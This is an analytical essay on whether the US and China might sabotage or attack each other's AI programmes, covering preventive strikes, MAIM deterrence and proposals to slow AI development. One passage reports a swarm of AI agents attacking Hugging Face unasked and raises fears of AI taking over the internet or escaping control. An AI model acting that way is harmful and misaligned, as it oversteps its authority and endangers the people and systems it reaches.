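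An attack might also fail. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be reliable enough to justify a war, partly because there is no obvious point at which to attack. Loading fuel into a reactor is a clear threshold, but AI improves a little every month, so a government that waits for proof of a breakthrough may act too late.

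The factor most likely to change quickly is how inevitable conflict seems. In 2026 the two countries held summits, extended a trade truce and opened a dialogue on AI. If they came to expect a war over Taiwan, they would see less to lose from an early attack on data centres, because they would no longer expect the peace to last.

Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments. Convincing leaders that AI will transform the world makes a preventive attack more likely, but keeping quiet leaves them unprepared for the transformation. He is right that informing leaders isn't obviously safe, but advisers probably can no longer keep the idea from them by staying quiet. Donald Trump already tells reporters that whoever wins in AI wins altogether. A president who believes that and knows nothing else about AI is more dangerous than one who has also heard why the advantage might be smaller or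 briefer than it sounds.

RAND has also watched people make these choices in crisis exercises about the sudden arrival of AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants' advice to the US government depended on how much time they thought it had, which in turn depended on what they took AGI to be. Those who believed that AGI would favour whoever got it first wanted a more aggressive response, which the government could carry out only by bypassing its usual procedures. An aggressive response need not be an attack, and people in an exercise don't face the consequences of their advice. But the finding fits Burdette and Demelash's account of which beliefs are dangerous. It also adds a problem that their model leaves out, which is that bypassing the usual procedures could remove a chance to check whether the intelligence is right.

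### Could AI undo nuclear deterrence?

Fearon doubts that AGI would end the nuclear stalemate. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that no state could test either a disarming first strike or a perfect missile defence, and that a defender could keep important systems off outside networks. Even if AI gave a state a far larger economy and far better conventional forces, that state could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

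A first strike must be almost perfect to destroy all of a rival's weapons. Suppose the defender has 300 separately launchable weapons and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each. On average three will survive, and the chance that none does is only about 5%. To have an even chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need to raise that 99% to about 99.8%. Few leaders would attack even with an even chance of success, because a surviving weapon could hit their capital.

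This calculation assumes that each weapon survives or fails independently. An attacker with very capable AI might look for a single weakness that would let it disable them all at once, for instance in the communications leaders use to give orders. Rendall and colleagues warn that AI could be a potent tool against cyber defences and could threaten command and control. The defender can protect itself by isolating those systems, as Fearon suggests, or by letting local commanders or machines decide to launch, though the latter would make an accidental war more likely.

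If Fearon is right, a state that loses the AI race may become relatively poor and weak but will not be helpless, so states have much less reason to start a war to avoid losing. Fearon is more worried that AGI could help individuals and small groups make biological or chemical weapons, or undermine trust within societies. Bombing a rival's data centres would do little to prevent this once such AI was widely available.

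Rendall and colleagues answer that fear of a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis even if the fear were unjustified. Miles Brundage similarly warns in the RAND collection that a state might feel an "imperative to strike first" if it believed its rival was close to neutralising its deterrent. A frightened government could therefore attack even if Fearon is right about the technology.

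Rendall and colleagues also question whether people can judge such matters at all, since someone speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like a gorilla wondering how humans could defeat it. This is a fair reason not to be confident in Fearon's conclusion, but a poor reason to attack, because a government that can't predict what its rival's AI will do also can't know that the AI will give its rival a decisive advantage.

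They cite the American response to Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962 as evidence that a state might still risk nuclear war to avoid being at a rival's mercy. The crisis only partly supports this. John F. Kennedy accepted a serious risk of nuclear war, but he rejected the air strikes his generals recommended. He chose a naval blockade and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. A president who feared Chinese superintelligence might look for a similar step short of bombing.

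A government that fears an attack can also make one less worthwhile by hardening or hiding its AI facilities. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its whole AI industry more resilient, whoever is ahead.

### How much time past attacks gained

The model assumes that a war settles the matter permanently. Real attacks on weapons programmes have usually delayed them rather than ended them, and experts disagree about how long the delays were.

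On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that France was building for Iraq near Baghdad. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs. Amos Yadlin, one of the pilots, later recalled that his superiors expected the raid to delay Iraq by three to five years. Many Israelis regard it as a clear success because Iraq never rebuilt the reactor and had no nuclear weapon when it invaded Kuwait in 1990.

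Several scholars doubt this. Dan Reiter argued in 2005 that the reactor was badly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and that French technicians and international inspectors would probably have noticed an attempt. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded that Iraq had pursued a bomb hesitantly before the raid and became determined to build one after it. Iraq started to enrich uranium in secret and gave the work far more money and staff. It had made considerable progress by 1991, when defeat in the Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the effort. No one can know what Iraq would have done with an intact reactor, but if Braut-Hegghammer is right, the raid delayed Iraq's plutonium route to a bomb while speeding up its pursuit of enriched uranium.

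Stuxnet was malicious software that damaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran in about 2009 and 2010. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially admitted it. Outside analysts estimated that Iran had to replace about 1,000 of its nearly 9,000 centrifuges there. The New York Times reported in 2012 that Obama administration officials estimated the attack had set Iran's nuclear programme back by 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka disagreed in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), noting that Iran's production of enriched uranium kept growing through the period and arguing that the attack taught Iran to protect its facilities better. The centrifuges also often broke down on their own because their design was unreliable, so it is hard to say how many of the failures Stuxnet caused.

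In June 2025 Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites and killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists. On 22 June American bombers hit the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz, and an American submarine fired cruise missiles at a complex at Isfahan. Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the sites. An early assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence agency estimated that they had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by only a few months. The director of the CIA then said Iran would need years to rebuild several facilities, and the Pentagon later estimated a delay of one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, thought Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months.

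These estimates differ partly because some measure the time Iran would need to rebuild an entire industry, and others the much shorter time it would need to make one bomb from existing material. Before the strikes Iran had about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further. Inspectors lost track of this material, and Iran stopped cooperating with them soon afterwards. In 2026 the United States and Israel were at war with Iran again. Supporters of the 2025 strikes can argue that any delay was worth having and that the attackers could always return, while opponents can argue that an attack that has to be repeated within a year hasn't solved much.

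Neither Iraq nor Iran could reply with nuclear weapons. The closest precedent for an attack by one great power on another is the strike American officials considered in 1963 and 1964 to destroy China's nuclear facilities before it could test a bomb. Kennedy's envoy sounded out Moscow about the idea. The officials decided against it, although China had no bomb yet and the United States had thousands. China tested its first weapon in October 1964. The two countries later coexisted as nuclear powers, which suggests that leaders may exaggerate how intolerable a rival's new technology will be.

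### What an attack on data centres would gain

Some parts of an AI programme are harder to destroy than a reactor, and others are easier. Its most valuable product is a file of model weights, which its owners can copy to many places before an attack, and thousands of researchers know the methods. The chips are much more vulnerable because they are in large buildings that satellites can photograph. China can't easily replace its best chips while American export controls are in force. The United States would also struggle to replace a large loss, because Taiwan makes most of its chips.

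If each doubling of China's computing power is worth a little over three months of progress, destroying half of it would set China back by about three months. To set it back by a year, an attacker would have to destroy more than nine-tenths. These estimated delays are very rough, and they could be too low for an attack that hit the one site where a developer was training its next flagship model. They also leave out the other disruption a war would cause. But destroying half of China's computing power would be an enormous act of war, and the delay would be about half as long as China's present lag.

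A short delay would be worth much more if AI were improving many times faster than it is today. But that pace would also give leaders less time to decide, and any capable model whose weights survived the attack could help its owners recover.

Washington could cut off the computing power that China rents abroad by asking the host countries to act or by using licences. Only bombing could cut off the computing power in China itself.

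The Iranian drone attacks on Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026 differed from a preventive attack on a rival's AI programme. Iran was already fighting the United States, so it didn't have to decide whether slowing American AI was worth starting a war. Retaliation is the likelier motive, because Iran had no leading AI programme of its own that could benefit from a delay. The states whose territory it hit also had no nuclear weapons.

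The damage also provides little evidence about AI development, because the loss of ordinary cloud sites can't show how far destroying a training site would set a developer back. TechRadar claims that the attacks knocked American war-fighting systems offline, but gives no source.

The attacks are better evidence of how vulnerable data centres are. A few drones put large commercial sites out of action for months. American companies that plan to train models in the Gulf now have to consider the risk of attack from any neighbour that has drones and a dispute with the United States.

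## Deterrence by threat of sabotage

A preventive attack on a rival's AI would risk a terrible war and might gain only a few months. But the threat alone might deter the rival, if it expected any bid for AI dominance to end in sabotage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research group. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the training-data company Scale AI when the paper came out in March 2025.

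The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear stalemate in which a state that attacks first can expect its victim to destroy it in return. Under MAIM, states threaten each other's AI projects instead of cities.

### How the threat is meant to work

The paper argues that any great power would act if a rival were approaching superintelligence alone. The rival could dominate every other state if it kept control of its AI, and losing control would endanger everyone, including its allies. Other states would therefore have a reason to disable the project whether or not they trusted the government behind it.

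Hendrycks and his co-authors worry most about an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems would do AI research entirely by themselves and design their own successors, instead of only assisting human researchers as they do today. They argue that this could make a small lead decisive.

A state that wanted to stop such a project could escalate in steps:

1. It spies on the project to learn how far it has got.
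2. It secretly disrupts the work, so that the victim may not know who did it.
3. It attacks the project's computers openly.
4. It bombs data centres or the power supply behind them.
5. It threatens things that have nothing to do with AI, which could mean a general war.

The paper treats physical strikes as a last resort. Starting with the mildest step gives the rival time to back down and shows the attacker whether anything harsher is needed.

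Hendrycks and his co-authors also recommend ways to keep a crisis from escalating. They say governments should tell each other which projects they would consider intolerable and how they would respond. Governments should also build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and avoid fortifying them so heavily that only a large attack could succeed. Inspections and ways of locating chips could gradually replace some of the spying.

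### A forecast and a recommendation

MAIM is both a prediction that states will sabotage threatening AI projects and a proposal for organising that sabotage so that it keeps the peace. Wildeford and Delaney complain in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the paper does not clearly separate the two. In a reply beneath their essay, a defender of the paper granted that the paper could have been clearer.

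The prediction also varies in strength. The paper's abstract says MAIM "already describes" the position of the AI superpowers, while its answers to common questions say only that such a regime "may soon exist". TIME's version for general readers, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, predicts that MAIM will "become the default regime".

The strongest version of the deterrence claim is true only in the sense that the United States and China could probably damage each other's AI projects if they tried. The threat does not yet appear to deter anyone. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that most leading AI companies plan to automate AI research. The companies would be unlikely to announce this so openly if they expected it to provoke foreign sabotage.

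The recommendation's value depends on whether the prediction is right. If states would attack each other's projects anyway, agreed limits and gradual escalation should make war less likely. If they wouldn't, a doctrine of preparing such attacks creates a new danger. The paper says it doesn't advocate attacks, but armed forces that adopted its recommendations would have to plan for them.

### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

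| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What a state threatens | The rival's cities and society | The rival's AI project, at least at first |
| When it acts on the threat | After the rival attacks | Before the rival's project succeeds |
| Whether it can see what it is responding to | Satellites and radar detect a missile launch within minutes | Data centres are visible, but progress in research mostly isn't |
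| Whether it can act more than once | Hardly, since one large exchange would ruin both sides | Yes, especially with milder forms of sabotage |

The most important difference between MAD and MAIM is timing. Under MAD, a state can safely do nothing as long as its rival does too, because each side's weapons would survive a first strike. MAIM, by contrast, calls for states to strike first. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND objects that this "inverts the true logic" of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to gain from a first strike.

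Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM relies on striking first, but think it is unhelpful to judge it by the standards of MAD. MAD has helped prevent nuclear war for most of a century, but they argue that MAIM only has to hold off a dangerous project for some years, until states can arrange something more stable.

Wildeford and Delaney note that a victim of sabotage, unlike a victim of nuclear attack, may not know who attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this doesn't matter, because a developer who expects sabotage has a reason to hold back even if it could never identify the culprit. That is right, but they also argue that a state can use early, mild sabotage to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. The warning works only if the rival recognises the sabotage and knows who is behind it. For example, a company that blames a spoiled training run on its own engineers will start again.

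A threat of repeated sabotage has some advantages. No single attempt has to be devastating, and both countries would survive if the threat failed to deter. Suppose each attempt has a 30% chance of seriously disrupting a project. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 83%. But victims learn from each attempt, and if they learn enough to halve the next one's chance of success, the chance that at least one of five succeeds falls to 48%.

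### The argument step by step

For the threat to keep a leading state from racing to superintelligence, five things have to be true:

1. The lagging state expects the leader's superintelligence to leave it almost powerless.
2. It can recognise the dangerous project in time.
3. It can disable the project, or delay it long enough to matter.
4. It thinks the delay is worth the risk of war.
5. The leader believes all this and holds back.

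The most careful estimate of how likely this is comes from Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a December 2025 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Delaney assumes the United States is the leader and reduces the argument to three claims. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to be nearly powerless if the United States alone has superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack. If China does that, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The chance that all three happen is therefore about 25%.

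The same figures imply a 17% chance that China attacks successfully and the United States does not back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). That wouldn't necessarily mean war, since the United States might just rebuild and carry on, but the risk is large compared with a 25% chance of success. The estimate also leaves out the best outcome, in which the threat works and China never has to attack. These figures are one analyst's guesses, useful mainly for showing that the argument can fail at several points even if each step is more likely than not.

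### Would the lagging state expect to be left powerless?

The threat to China depends on how far its AI lags behind that of the United States. If China stayed a few months behind at a normal pace of progress, it would have little to fear. Wildeford and Delaney add that China might steal the model weights of an American superintelligence, and that its nuclear weapons would probably still deter an attack. Delaney also distinguishes being able to defeat China from being able to do so without heavy losses. The United States might prefer to trade even if it were certain to win, particularly if a few Chinese warheads could reach its cities.

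Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an intelligence recursion could turn a lead of months into an insurmountable one, and that no government will stake its survival on AI companies being wrong about this. They add that no state could trust a rival's promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. Delaney considers whether the United States could offer a guarantee by training its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block anyone who tried to build a replacement without that rule. He doubts that Washington would accept such a strict limit. China would also need a way to check that the AI had this rule.

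In an essay from early 2026, Mazarr questions whether the sudden leap will come. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others, and to need years to turn discoveries into working weapons or factories. He also reports that most Chinese experts expect the competition to be gradual. If they still expect this when American AI becomes much more powerful, China may not feel threatened enough to act. Delaney thinks doubts about a sudden leap could leave China "blindsided", which would weaken deterrence but might prevent a war.

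### Could it recognise the danger in time?

A state that relies on threats needs a *red line*, an act it has warned it will not tolerate. A missile launch is an obvious example. AI improves too gradually for there to be an equally clear red line, and Mazarr raises the same objection to preventive attack.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, gives several reasons in *Refining MAIM* (2025) why outsiders would struggle to judge how close a project was to the line. A model trained to write better software also gets better at AI research, so a developer can approach the line without aiming for it. Developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do. A model can also become considerably more capable after its main training, when its developer gives it better tools or trains it further. A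 foreign intelligence agency has to make these judgments from a distance, partly by interpreting the opinions of the researchers it spies on.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* similarly argues that the chips, computing power and data centres outsiders can see are imperfect signs of progress. Hendrycks and Khoja attribute the argument to Jason Ross Arnold and give three answers to it.

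They say, first, that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. This is true, but mistakes are more dangerous if states have committed to attack on uncertain evidence. In their commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other almost to the point of paranoia.

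They also argue that a red line can be vague. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and nobody has tested how destructive it would have to be. Delaney gives the example of a Russian jet or drone entering NATO airspace, which may or may not be shot down. These comparisons are only partly convincing, because a pilot knows when he has crossed a border and a hacker knows when he has caused a blackout, but an AI company might cross a vague line without realising it.

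Finally, they cite projections that a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to respond. MIRI takes seriously the possibility that it would happen too fast for that. Delaney points out that MAIM works best when progress is neither too fast nor too slow. If AI improves too fast, China won't notice in time, but if it improves slowly enough, the United States may never gain a decisive advantage, which would leave China no reason to attack.

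Inspections would help, and according to the paper, the threat of sabotage should persuade rivals to accept them. MIRI considers this circular. A state that can't tell whether its rival has crossed the line can't credibly threaten to punish it for crossing, so it can't use that threat to demand inspections. But ordinary espionage might reveal enough to support a rough threat, which could then bring better access. If espionage reveals too little, MIRI thinks the state would have to threaten something other than the dangerous project, and that the rival would regard this as blackmail.

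### Could it disable the project?

Hendrycks and Khoja think AI development is easy to disrupt. It needs data centres that cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that their owners can't easily hide them underground. Most developers have lax security, and a powerful state could interrupt the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer could fix these weaknesses, but doing so would take time and money and slow its progress.

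MIRI doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project. Developers monitor training closely and can restore a saved copy if something goes wrong. Their hardware differs from site to site, so one form of attack is unlikely to disable all of it. MIRI's essay also reports that in exercises where people played the American and Chinese governments, the two sides often sabotaged each other secretly. Both kept advancing, but more slowly, and no form of attack stopped AI development. A handful of exercises can't show what would happen in reality, and the results depended partly on what the organisers assumed sabotage could do.

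Delaying the leader may be enough if the follower only wants to prevent it from gaining a decisive advantage. If the leader is seven months ahead and sabotage delays it by six, the lead shrinks to one month. But if the leader delays the follower by six months too, the lead is still seven months. Mutual sabotage also leaves the leader's AI just as likely to escape human control once it is finished, unless someone uses the extra time to make it safer.

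Delaney writes that the United States might not dare to use an American model for military planning if China had tampered with it, or merely claimed to have done so. That would reduce its military advantage without destroying any equipment. The doubt could also be dangerous in a crisis, when officials might be unsure whether their own systems were giving them good advice.

### Would a delay be worth the risk of war?

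Even a limited attack could lead to a much larger conflict. Wildeford and Delaney cite a 2018 American policy document under which the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might choose to risk American domination rather than nuclear war. They could also hope to catch up by copying or stealing American advances, which would make an attack unnecessary.

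Hendrycks and Khoja use the same American threat for the opposite purpose, to argue that a vague warning can deter. But if the threat deters other countries from attacking the American power grid, it should also deter them from openly attacking American data centres. The example therefore supports their view of red lines but weakens their case that China would carry out its threat.

Proponents' best argument that the threat is believable is that a state can begin with low-risk acts. Intelligence agencies already spy on foreign developers and prepare ways to disrupt them as part of their job. China could start there and go further only if the United States continued its AI development. Each step would also show that the previous warnings had been serious. This argument makes the threat of mild sabotage quite believable, but it is weaker for the later steps. If mild sabotage fails because the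 United States has strengthened its defences, China has to choose between giving up and doing something much more dangerous.

Norms currently also discourage an attack. Most people regard training a large AI model as ordinary business and bombing a data centre as an act of war. Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a bid for total dominance is itself coercive, and that stopping it is self-defence. They expect opinion to change as officials understand the stakes, and point out that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930. Opinion may change, but China would have to act before its own officials, its allies and the American public had all accepted the new view.

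A third country might be quicker to act than China. Russia has little prospect of building leading AI models, so it has less to lose from a general slowdown. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that such a state might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. An agreement between the United States and China on what each would tolerate might not satisfy Russia.

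### Would the leader hold back?

Rehman and colleagues object that the United States may as well continue its project even though China might destroy it, because giving the project up would also mean losing it.

Scholars of deterrence distinguish threats to make an action fail (denial) from threats to make the actor suffer for it in other ways (punishment). An invented example shows why denial alone may not be enough. Suppose sole possession of superintelligence is worth 10 to the leader, a failed attempt wastes an investment worth 1, and holding back is worth 0. If the chance of success is *s*, trying is worthwhile when

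10*s* − (1 − *s*) > 0,

that is, when *s* is more than 1/11, or about 9%. Sabotage would have to stop the project more than nine times in ten to deter it. If failure also brought punishment worth another 9, the leader would need a 50% chance of success. But if the leader expected holding back to let its rival win, which it valued at −3, it would accept even that punishment for a 35% chance.

This is why MIRI fears that MAIM would drift from sabotage towards threats of wider war. Denial is usually the more stable kind of threat because it endangers only the project, but here it is unlikely to be reliable enough. On these numbers, the leader's decision to hold back also depends heavily on what it expects to happen if it does. Delaney argues that if China were worried enough to attack American projects, it would probably also agree to limit its own, which would make it much easier for the United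 States to back down. If China attacked American AI while racing ahead with its own, it would probably provoke escalation.

Hendrycks and Khoja claim that the threat is useful even against a leading country that can't be deterred. That country would have to spend money on protection, might choose less alarming research methods, and would reveal its intentions if it ignored repeated warnings. The last benefit is doubtful, because a country that protects its data centres after they are sabotaged may only want to prevent more sabotage.

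The leader could also make threats. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the United States might promise massive retaliation for any attack on its AI, strengthen its defences and hide its progress. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines. If China had promised to attack unless the United States stopped, and the United States had promised to retaliate, neither could back down without seeming weak. China has also issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing, so Washington might wrongly assume that China was bluffing.

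### A hard case: software research at many sites

MAIM is easiest to imagine when a rival is training a huge model in a single building. Suppose instead that North leads South, and that North's decisive gains come from better software. Thousands of copies of its best model work as researchers in 30 data centres, which also serve ordinary customers. The copies test new algorithms on small models and exchange short reports. No single site is essential, and little data travels between sites.

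South could see North's data centers, estimate how much electricity they use and count some of the chips that go into them. This would show how much computing power North has, but not what North uses it for, because a model doing research looks much the same from outside as a model answering customers' questions. South might notice that North was serving fewer customers, had stopped publishing research or was keeping its best model to itself, but each of these has an innocent explanation. Only someone with inside access could tell how much of the research people still did, and even the developer might not be sure how close it was to full automation.

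South has several places to draw a red line:

| South objects when | What it could observe | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| North exceeds a total amount of computing power | Much of it, from outside | It also restricts ordinary uses of AI |
| North concentrates too much computing power at one site | Much of it, from outside | North's project never crosses the line |
| AI does more than a set share of North's research | Very little without inside access | Nobody agrees how to measure the share |
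| AI does all of North's research | Very little without inside access | Little time may be left |

Hendrycks and his co-authors favour the last of these, while MIRI wants to draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power. MIRI accepts that this would delay some of AI's benefits. But North's project shows that a limit on concentration could miss the danger entirely. A limit on total computing power would also become less effective as software improved. If the computing power needed for a given result halved every year, a limit set at a tenth of what superintelligence would need today would allow North to build it after about three years and four months.

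If South draws the line too late, it may have no time to use the gentler steps. Suppose North needs 12 months to get from full automation to a decisive lead. South takes four months to be sure of what is happening and five to escalate gradually, with pauses for North to back down, which leaves three months to spare. If North needs only six months, South is three months too late. South would then have to either act before full automation, when North could truthfully say that people were still in charge of its research, or skip the warnings and start with something violent. North might also hurry, because, as Mazarr observes, a state that reaches superintelligence before its rival strikes can probably prevent the strike.

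Drawing the line too early has different dangers, which come from false alarms. Suppose South watches 20 large research projects, one of which is a real bid for dominance. Its intelligence service recognises a real bid 90% of the time and wrongly raises the alarm about 10% of the other projects. South can then expect 0.9 correct alarms and 1.9 false ones, so about two in three alarms concern ordinary research. A false alarm does little harm if it only leads to more spying, but if it leads to an attack, it could start a war and would lead other developers to hide their work.

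Sabotage would also delay such a project less than it would delay one with a single training site, and it would harm more bystanders. If South disabled ten of the 30 data centres and research slowed in proportion, the remaining 12 months of work would take 18. North would still have everything it had learned, and the banks and hospitals that relied on those ten sites would lose their computing services.

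Defenders of MAIM have two good replies. The first is that North may still need one very large training run to turn its better software into superintelligence, which would give South a visible target and a clearer warning. The second is that states that prefer to remain vulnerable to each other could agree to keep their computing power in a few large centres. A state might also threaten to attack a rival's project for being hidden or fortified, before knowing its purpose. But such an agreement would require North to give up dispersed computing, which also protects it against accidents and terrorists, and it would be hard to enforce if ordinary data centres were good enough for the research.

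### Staying vulnerable or becoming resilient

MAIM depends on each side's projects staying open to attack, which conflicts with how companies and governments normally think about security. Delaney writes that someone who preferred MAIM to an American race might recommend that developers build in remote places and not adopt the highest level of cybersecurity, which is meant to withstand the most capable states. China could then see what they were doing and would be less likely to resort to missiles.

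Weak security would also help thieves, though. Hendrycks and his co-authors want to keep powerful AI away from terrorists, and if Chinese intelligence can reach a model, others may be able to as well. A compromise might be to guard the weights closely while giving rivals information about the project by other means, but that needs the kind of cooperation MAIM is supposed to bring about.

In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see some appeal in MAIM because it would slow both sides instead of speeding them up. But they warn that strong security could create a dangerously unstable situation, because only missiles could threaten AI projects that had become very resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage. MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) likewise argues that stability depends on each side having enough visibility into the other's projects and enough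 ability to sabotage them. Better defences could remove both conditions.

Two RAND proposals from 2026 still recommend resilience. Frelinger and Mueller believe their plan would also avoid disrupting American technological progress. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI, and that the United States hide, disperse and defend parts of its own. The United States would also prepare society for AI-assisted terrorism and accidents, which he considers more likely than a sudden bid for world domination.

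Mazarr's plan is better than MAIM if he is right that progress will be gradual, because neither side would face a moment when it had to attack or be dominated. If he is wrong, a state might find that its rival was close to a decisive advantage and that only a very large attack could stop it. Mazarr also wants the United States to learn as much as possible about Chinese AI while concealing parts of American AI. China could reasonably do the same, and each would then know less about the other when misjudging the other's progress would be most dangerous.

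## Slowing down together, and the argument for a longer lead first

The United States and China could each slow their own AI development instead of trying to slow the other's. The best-known American proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), calls on AI companies to improve their models more slowly, but it also includes measures to hold China back. Amodei thinks progress has become drastically faster since about the summer because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. He was also alarmed when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet.

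He proposes three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic has committed to this already.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

The lead matters in the second step because if American companies slow down by more than their lead and Chinese ones don't slow down at all, the Chinese companies will overtake them. Amodei therefore wants to lengthen the lead. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* lists his methods, which include withholding advanced chips and cracking down on smuggling and unauthorised distillation. He expects these measures to widen the lead significantly over the next three to five years.

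### The arithmetic

Suppose the leader is six months ahead. The table shows what happens over one year, with progress measured in months at the normal pace.

| Leader's pace | Rival's pace | Leader's progress | Lead after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| normal | half | 12 | 12 |
| three-quarters | half | 9 | 9 |
| half | normal | 6 | 0 |
| half | three-quarters | 6 | 3 |
| half | half | 6 | 6 |

In the first row, the leader halves its rival's pace and doubles its lead. In the second, the rival retaliates and cuts the leader's pace by a quarter, so the lead grows only to nine months. If retaliation halved the leader's pace, the lead would not grow at all. China could slow American AI development somewhat by retaliating. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told NDTV that the American AI boom relies on many data-centre components from China.

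A leader that works at half pace while its rival continues normally loses six months of its lead every year, so a six-month lead lasts one year and a twelve-month lead lasts two. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risks, if developers used it to make their models safer. Against a rival that doesn't slow down, that delay requires a lead of 12 to 24 months. The present lead would allow a delay of about half a year, but Anthropic said in May that a lead of 12 to 24 months might be possible if the US government stopped chip smuggling and distillation.

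But it would take one year of halving China's pace to lengthen the lead from 6 months to 12, and three years to reach 24. Amodei expects the dangers within 6 to 12 months, so if American companies kept going at full speed, they would run into them before the longer lead was ready. If he is right, the longer lead can't really come first. He writes that his steps needn't be taken strictly in order. The version that fits his timetable is to slow down now, within the existing lead, while holding China back. As long as both countries moved at half pace, as in the last row, the lead would stay at six months.

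Halving China's pace is a generous assumption, though. A rough estimate suggests that Chinese developers would be set back nearly three months if they lost all the computing power they rent abroad or get from smuggled chips. Halving their pace for a year would set them back six months.

### Does the rival keep going when the leader slows?

The third row of the table assumes that China's pace doesn't depend on America's. ChinaTalk disputes this, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models and methods. It considers two kinds of slowdown. In one, the United States limits its companies' use of resources such as computing power or AI that automates AI research. In the other, the companies keep building but test each model for longer before they release it.

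A limit on computing power that made American companies give up half of theirs would shorten their lead by only about three months. The top American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, and each doubling is worth a little over three months.

Later releases might not reduce the lead at all. Suppose China gains six months of progress by learning from American models. If American companies hold each model back for an extra six months, Chinese developers also have to wait six months longer to learn from it. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could probably regulate its own companies without losing its lead, even if China agreed to nothing. The estimates behind this conclusion are uncertain, but the fourth row of the table is probably closer to the truth than the third.

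Stopping distillation, as Amodei wants, would lengthen the American lead but also make it shrink faster once America slowed down. China's pace would depend less on America's, so an American slowdown would no longer slow China much. Anthropic says that hiding its models' reasoning has cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects them to find ways around this.

### Measuring the lead

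To slow down by no more than its lead, a country has to know how large the lead is. Most estimates compare models by release date. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the usual estimate of seven, because American companies often hold back their best models for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. If that is right, a government that relied on public tests would slow down less than it safely could. If Chinese developers had strong unreleased models instead, the government would slow down too much.

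It is also unclear which abilities should count. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks how a marginal advantage in frontier models would become military domination, when factories, energy, minerals and alliances also matter. The country whose models write better software, for example, may not be the one that can build more drones, so a good score on a coding test would not reassure someone who fears the drones.

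### Would any lead be large enough?

Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead the United States would need before it could comfortably slow down. Nobody had a clear answer. She writes that the implicit answer, judging by American policy, is "the larger, the better".

She explains this mainly by anxiety. Tests have consistently shown China behind, yet many people still feel the shock of early 2025, when DeepSeek released a model that was much better than they expected. They look for Chinese advantages that the tests might miss, such as talent, electricity, data or the wide use of Chinese open models. Qian thinks most of these matter little for frontier AI over the period of a slowdown. For instance, DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, and Chinese companies pay researchers about an eighth of what American ones do. But people can still cite each claimed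 advantage as a reason to wait, and "get ahead first" would then be a permanent argument against slowing down.

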